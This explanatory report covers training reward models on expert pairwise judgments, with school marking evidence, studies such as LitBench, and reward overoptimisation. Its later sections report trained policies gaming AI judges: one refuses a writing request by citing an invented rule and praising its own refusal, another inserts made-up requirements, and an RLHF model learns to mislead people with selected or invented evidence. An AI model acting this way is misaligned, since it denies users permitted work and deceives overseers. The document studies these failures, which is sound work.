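No More Marking recommends that AI make 90 per cent of the choices and teachers 10 per cent, giving each script about 18 AI views and two teacher views. This saves a lot of time. In one school, a head of department did all the human judging for 269 pupils in an hour and 12 minutes. Two human views of each script require 269 comparisons, so she spent about 16 seconds per comparison.

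The teachers' choices can show whether the AI is going wrong across thousands of scripts, but they do little to catch errors in an individual pupil's score. Even if a script is compared with two others of equal quality whose scores are already known, the standard error is 1.4 logits, or about 28 points on the company's scale. If the AI placed a script 20 points too high, the teachers' choices would usually not reveal it.

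No More Marking used to rely on a misfit statistic to check teachers' judging, but its *AI-enhanced CJ* help page warns that this is unreliable when AI makes most of the choices. It recommends that schools monitor each teacher's agreement with the AI instead. By that measure, a teacher who notices a quality the AI misses will look like a poor judge. If schools responded by removing such teachers or encouraging them to conform, agreement would rise, but teachers would become a less useful check on the AI.

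Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) states that using AI as the only means of awarding marks in England's public exams breaks the regulator's rules, which require human judgment. Ofqual considers AI promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It is concerned about bias and about whether students could challenge a mark that nobody can reliably explain. It also wants evidence for each use, since marking mathematics is very different from marking English.

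New Zealand's qualifications authority (NZQA) used its own AI model to assess a national writing standard in May 2026, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. People check many of the results, especially those close to the pass mark.

Ofqual's demand for specific evidence also applies to an AI developer choosing training labels, although its objections about students' rights do not. Good agreement on children's writing is weak evidence that the same AI model can replace doctors, and the fall from 83 to 77 per cent in history suggests that agreement can drop even between school subjects. The online note *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports that, on complex professional work, an AI grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. From these figures, the equations above give 75 per cent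 agreement with the consensus for the AI and 82 per cent for an expert. The grader, which OpenAI made, was also less accurate on the work of capable OpenAI models.

### Models trained on people's choices

A reward model trained on choices can learn preferences that nobody has written down, whereas prompting a model requires someone to put the standard into words. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on short stories. It used 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to writing prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. The best trained reward models matched this label on 78 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 73 per cent for the best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 56 to 60 per cent for small open models. Much stronger prompted models have appeared since.

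Careful selection of pairs mattered more than quantity. The researchers dropped pairs with similar numbers of upvotes, balanced the lengths of the stories, and kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, so its lead could not come from having had longer to collect votes. Accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent without the date check and at 70 per cent without the length balancing, although both of these datasets had at least nine times as many pairs as the fully filtered one. Without the length balancing, the reward model was also strongly biased towards longer stories.

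The 78 per cent is not directly comparable with the school results. Dropping pairs with similar votes removed many of the hardest cases. The labels also come from forum visitors, not experts, and the voters may never have read the two stories side by side.

The reward model performed much worse on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best to the one it ranked worst only 56.4 per cent of the time. The two stories in each pair were as far apart as possible on the reward model's scale, so by Brocai and Becker's argument this result is more worrying than errors on close pairs would be. The AI stories may all have been similar in quality. The reward model may also have relied on features that distinguish between human stories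 but not between AI ones. Singh and colleagues' judges similarly lost accuracy on answers from newer models.

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech used teachers' preferences more directly in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, a 2025 study of a university probability course. Their system showed teaching assistants two AI-written comments on each student's answer, and the assistants could choose one, edit one or write their own. The system recorded any edited or new comment as preferred to both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers used these preferences, about 1,400 examples on average, to train an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

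Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's comments 56.8 per cent of the time and those of GPT-4o, a much larger model, 40.2 per cent. A modest number of expert preferences can therefore adapt a small model to one course. But DPO has no separate reward model, so the study did not measure how accurately a model could predict the assistants' choices. Some of the improvement may have come from imitating comments the assistants wrote themselves.

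The trained model's comments differed from the teaching staff's in some respects. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the comments for particular qualities. Only 16 per cent of the trained model's comments suggested an improvement, compared with 23 per cent of GPT-4o's and 32 per cent of the teaching staff's. The trained model was also the most consistently positive of the three. Perhaps busy staff picked pleasant comments from the pairs they were shown, even though they would have written something more demanding themselves. If so, training on their choices taught the model which comments they would accept rather than the kind they would write.

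### Expert and lay labels

Expert labels cost more, so a developer needs to know how much accuracy would be lost by using lay judges. McMahon and Jones's Irish study allows a rough estimate. Teachers' and students' scales of the same chemistry scripts correlated at 0.74. Given the reliability of each scale, the correlation would have been about 0.88 if both groups valued the same quality. Dividing 0.74 by 0.88 suggests that, without random error, the two standards would correlate at about 0.84. If both scales are bell-shaped, that correlation means they would put a random pair of scripts in the same order 82 per cent of the time.

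Even a reward model that had learned the students' standard perfectly would therefore contradict the teachers' standard on about 18 per cent of pairs, however many students supplied labels. By comparison, the calculations above suggest that a single teacher in No More Marking's assessments disagrees with the teachers' consensus 8 to 15 per cent of the time, though on a different task. One school with five teacher judges is a small basis for a general estimate. The gap probably varies a great deal between tasks, since almost anyone can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but a lay judge comparing two proofs may have little to go on except how they look.

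Reward models trained on experts' pairwise choices are hard to find. Fein and colleagues mention 2025 work by Chakrabarty and others that uses experts' edits of AI-written text, but they consider edits better suited to improving style than to judging whole stories. In law, Yang and colleagues prompted eight AI models to compare texts rather than training them on the lawyers' choices.

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on a large archive of teachers' choices about students' work. One such archive is No More Marking's database, which held 37,264,475 human decisions by January 2025, about 850 times as many as LitBench's training set. But in its guide for parents, updated in June 2026, the company promises that children's writing is "never used to train AI models". Another organisation would need permission from schools and families to collect a similar archive.

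An archive of teachers' pairwise judgments would have an advantage over ordinary preference data because each script is compared with about twenty others. Researchers could check a reward model's scores against a well-measured scale and find out whether its errors fell on close or distant pairs. The archive would also contain the teachers' biases, including any bias against untidy handwriting. A reward model trained only on transcripts would have no access to the handwriting, but if untidy writers also make more spelling mistakes, it could learn to penalise those mistakes more heavily than the teachers intended.

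## What happens when a policy is trained to maximise the learned score

A reward model that penalises spelling mistakes a little too heavily will still put most finished essays in about the right order. Training a policy on its scores is riskier, because the policy's answers gradually become unlike any the judges compared.

### Picking the highest score

The simplest way to use a score as a target is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of many answers. Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.8, and both true quality and error follow bell curves. Measured from the average answer,

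expected true quality = reliability × score

An answer that scores 3 standard deviations above average is therefore only 2.4 above average in true quality, on the same scale, and the other 0.6 is luck. A developer would need about 450 answers for the best one to score this high on average.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula and point out that this kind of error can never make selection harmful. A higher score still means a better answer on average, but expected quality falls further below the score as the score rises. For example, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 3.2.

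When judges share a bias, multiplying a high score by the reliability overestimates the script's expected quality. In the earlier example of judges who liked neat handwriting, unlimited judging raised the reliability to 1.00, but true quality made up only three-quarters of the variance in scores. A script that scores 3 standard deviations above average therefore has an expected quality 2.25 of those standard deviations above average, and neatness accounts for the rest.

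### Errors where nobody has judged

Training can do worse than selection because it can move the policy to answers that the judges' comparisons don't cover. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, where longer answers may be better within the range that judges saw, but not beyond it.

For example, suppose an answer L hundred words long has a true quality of L − 0.1L², which peaks at 500 words. Judges have compared only answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the reward model has learned the straight line that best fits the quality of those answers, 0.5 + 0.5L.

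| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 800 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

The judges made no mistakes, and on the lengths they saw, this reward model picks the better answer in every pair, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But a policy rewarded by it will keep lengthening its answers past 500 words, and at 1,000 words they are worthless.

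A reward model will score some unfamiliar answers too high and others too low. These errors might cancel over a random sample, but training makes the policy write more of the overrated answers and fewer of the underrated ones, so the errors no longer cancel. Training can also amplify a bias that the experts share. If bullet points raise the score, for example, the policy can add them to every answer.

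### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

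The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its probabilities depart from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score from picking the best of many answers was

gain = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished by d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point wastes the whole effort. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

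Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues warned that these patterns might stop holding once policies became capable enough to manipulate the reward model.

More recent work by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, adds the amount of data to the formula. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

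√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the gain by only about 40 per cent, and ten times as many justify a K only about 2.3 higher. The formula fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. However, the tests selected or reweighted answers from an existing model and did not train a policy. They therefore say little about training that leads to entirely new kinds of answer.

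### Refusals that scored nine out of nine

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies using rewards from AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller AI judges to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training policies, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

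| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (1 is perfect) | Its own scores late in training | Gold-standard judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 0.878 | Near 9 | Rise, then fall |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | High | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, never shown the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 0.860 | High | Rise, then fall |
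| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained on that reasoning | 0.859 | Near 9 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained on that reasoning | 0.893 | Near 9 | Keep rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers did not predict how it would perform in training. The judge with rubrics agreed most closely, but policies still learned to exploit it.

The answers behind the last two rows are worse than their scores suggest. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The gold-standard judge treated the rule as real and gave the answer 9. The researchers read 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.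 The judge was already instructed to mark down answers written to win a high score, and rewording the instructions did not help.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the policy beat the baseline model about 90 per cent of the time. Policies that started from two other models did less well there.

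Switching to pairwise judgment did not solve the problem. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned to insert invented requirements into its answers. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and penalise the other answer for not meeting them.

A human expert would reject a needless refusal at once, and newer AI judges may too, but training can also produce answers that mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They gave 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes to check each answer. Training against a reward model built from people's assessments of similar arguments raised approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65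 per cent, partly because the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Experts with more time might have caught more errors, but a developer who pays for 100,000 comparisons will be tempted to keep each one short.

### Training in rounds

If a policy eventually exploits any fixed reward model, the developer can pause training, ask experts to judge the policy's latest answers, update the reward model and resume. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much expert feedback this takes (Benton is not the exam researcher of that name). One small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for scarce human experts and gave each story or plan written feedback and a score. The reward came from a proxy judge,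 which was a copy of the same small model.

The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method that used fewer assessments recovered.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated, training stopped when the expert's scores fell | 8% | 39% |
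| Expert feedback added to the proxy's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy retrained on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

In the second method, the researchers collected about 100 expert assessments at regular intervals and updated the proxy once the expert's scores had clearly fallen. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Retrained proxies were harder to exploit, so they updated these on a fixed schedule instead.

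Even with these large reductions in the number of assessments, human experts would need a lot of time. A fiftyfold reduction left about 3,000 assessments for the stories, so a twentyfold reduction would leave about 7,500. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers took 4.7 minutes to score a text against a rubric. At that rate, 7,500 assessments would take nearly 590 hours, and written feedback would take longer.

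Written feedback seems to have been essential. When Ye and Benton trained the story proxy on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to overoptimise within 200 steps of every update. A choice between two answers usually carries even less information than a score, so a developer who collects preference pairs might benefit from asking for reasons too. Ye and Benton did not test pairwise choices and ran each method only once or twice.

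### Teaching to the test

Schools have a version of this problem when teachers and students learn what earns marks. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor American school district that published its schools' test results. In 1986, the median school's third-grade mathematics score was 4.25, the level of a typical student early in fourth grade. The district switched to a new test the next year, and the median fell to about 3.7. By 1990 it had recovered to 4.3.

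The researchers then gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools. The median score was 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 median. Students had apparently learned to do well on the new test without getting better at mathematics in general. Lack of effort on a test that did not count probably doesn't explain the result, because other students did about as well on a second version of the new test as on the official one. The evidence was weaker in reading, where students who took both tests in 1990 scored about the same on each.

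In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) rejects the belief that high stakes inflate scores by leading teachers to teach to the test. In this district, the gains in mathematics did not carry over to other tests, but results from one district are not enough to establish that the stakes were the cause.

Tests of writing can have similar effects. The Conversation's *Too many adjectives, not enough ideas* describes Australian students who learn that complex words earn extra marks in the national tests. One wrote, "I raced buoyantly out of my house back into the caged domain."

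A closer parallel to a reward model comes from the Pearson Test of English, where software scores essays by people seeking to qualify for jobs, courses and visas. Some test takers memorise templates, fluent essays with gaps for the topic, which coaches and influencers promote online. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, built a detector for Pearson. Each new version caught more templates at first, then fewer as test takers switched to new templates.

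Human raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw it, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. Experts who compare AI answers could have the same difficulty, because a stock opening looks fine in one answer and its repetition shows only to someone who reads many answers from the same policy.

The comparison with schools fails in several ways. Students get feedback far less often than a policy does, and they have limited memories. They also usually have some interest in learning the subject, whereas the reward may be all that shapes a policy's answers at this stage. Test takers discuss their methods in public, so Samant and colleagues could read online that the "algorithm had changed". A developer has to read a policy's answers to find out how it exploits the reward.

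One encouraging result from Pearson is that, after several updates to the scorer, online advice to test takers was increasingly to address the question and write correct English. Exploiting the scorer had become hard enough that doing the task was the better strategy.

### Remedies for three kinds of error

The best remedy for error in the learned score depends on whether the error comes from noise, a bias that judges share, or a lack of judgments on answers like the policy's.

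| Remedy | Noise | Shared bias | Lack of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More judgments per pair | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Judging a wider range of answers | Reduces it somewhat | No effect | Reduces it |
| Penalties for uncertainty | Reduces it | No effect | Helps where reward models disagree |
| Fresh expert labels | Little effect | No effect if the judges share the old bias | Reduces it |
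| Limits on how far the policy moves | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

Doubling the number of judgments per pair raises a reliability of 0.8 to 0.89, by the Spearman-Brown formula. The answer that scores 3 standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of 2.67 instead of 2.4. Extra judgments on the same pairs would change nothing in the answer-length example.

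If experts had also compared 400-word answers with 800-word ones, a sufficiently flexible reward model could have learned that quality eventually falls. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) provides some evidence from rubrics that wider coverage helps. Policies trained on the original rubrics improved early and then declined quickly. When the researchers refined the rubrics using varied, excellent answers, the improvement lasted much longer. But a developer can only cover the kinds of answer that somebody thinks of, and few people would have thought to ask experts about refusals that cite invented rules.

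**Penalties for uncertainty.** A developer can train several reward models and trust an answer less when the models disagree about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the usual rules for combining their scores, which are to take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score answer A at 3, 3 and 3, and answer B at 6, 4 and 2. B ranks higher by the average (4 to 3), but A ranks higher by the lowest score (3 to 2) and by the average minus half the variance (3 to 2.67).

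These penalties work only if the models make different mistakes. Three models that had learned the same straight line for length would all score 1,000 words highest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a developer averages more models, the policy approaches the one that their shared bias favours. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined verdicts of several AI models kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

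**Fresh expert labels.** New judgments of the policy's current answers cover the kinds of answers it now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with new labels for each, adds βd log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. In simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the improvement also began to level off after three rounds. The calculation also implies that fresh labels do not remove the loss from noise.

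New labels cannot correct a bias that the new judges share with the old ones, and may reinforce it. If the people in Wen and colleagues' study had supplied the next round of labels, they would have approved most of the wrong answers, and the updated reward model would have learned to reward those answers. The developer needs different judgments, for example from specialists with time to check the evidence. Anchor pairs would not reveal the problem, because their answers never change.

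A penalty on KL divergence limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. It doesn't correct errors in the learned score, but it can stop the policy before they do much damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. It failed in Liu and colleagues' study, where policies trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited that judge at all four penalty strengths the researchers tried. KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk, since a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour.

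Developers need expert checks to stop training at the right point. Suppose experts compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points, so a fall from 50 to 45 per cent would probably go unnoticed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, the developer needs about 780 comparisons, which would take about 25 hours at the lawyers' speed of 1.9 minutes each. The developer also has to repeat the check throughout training.
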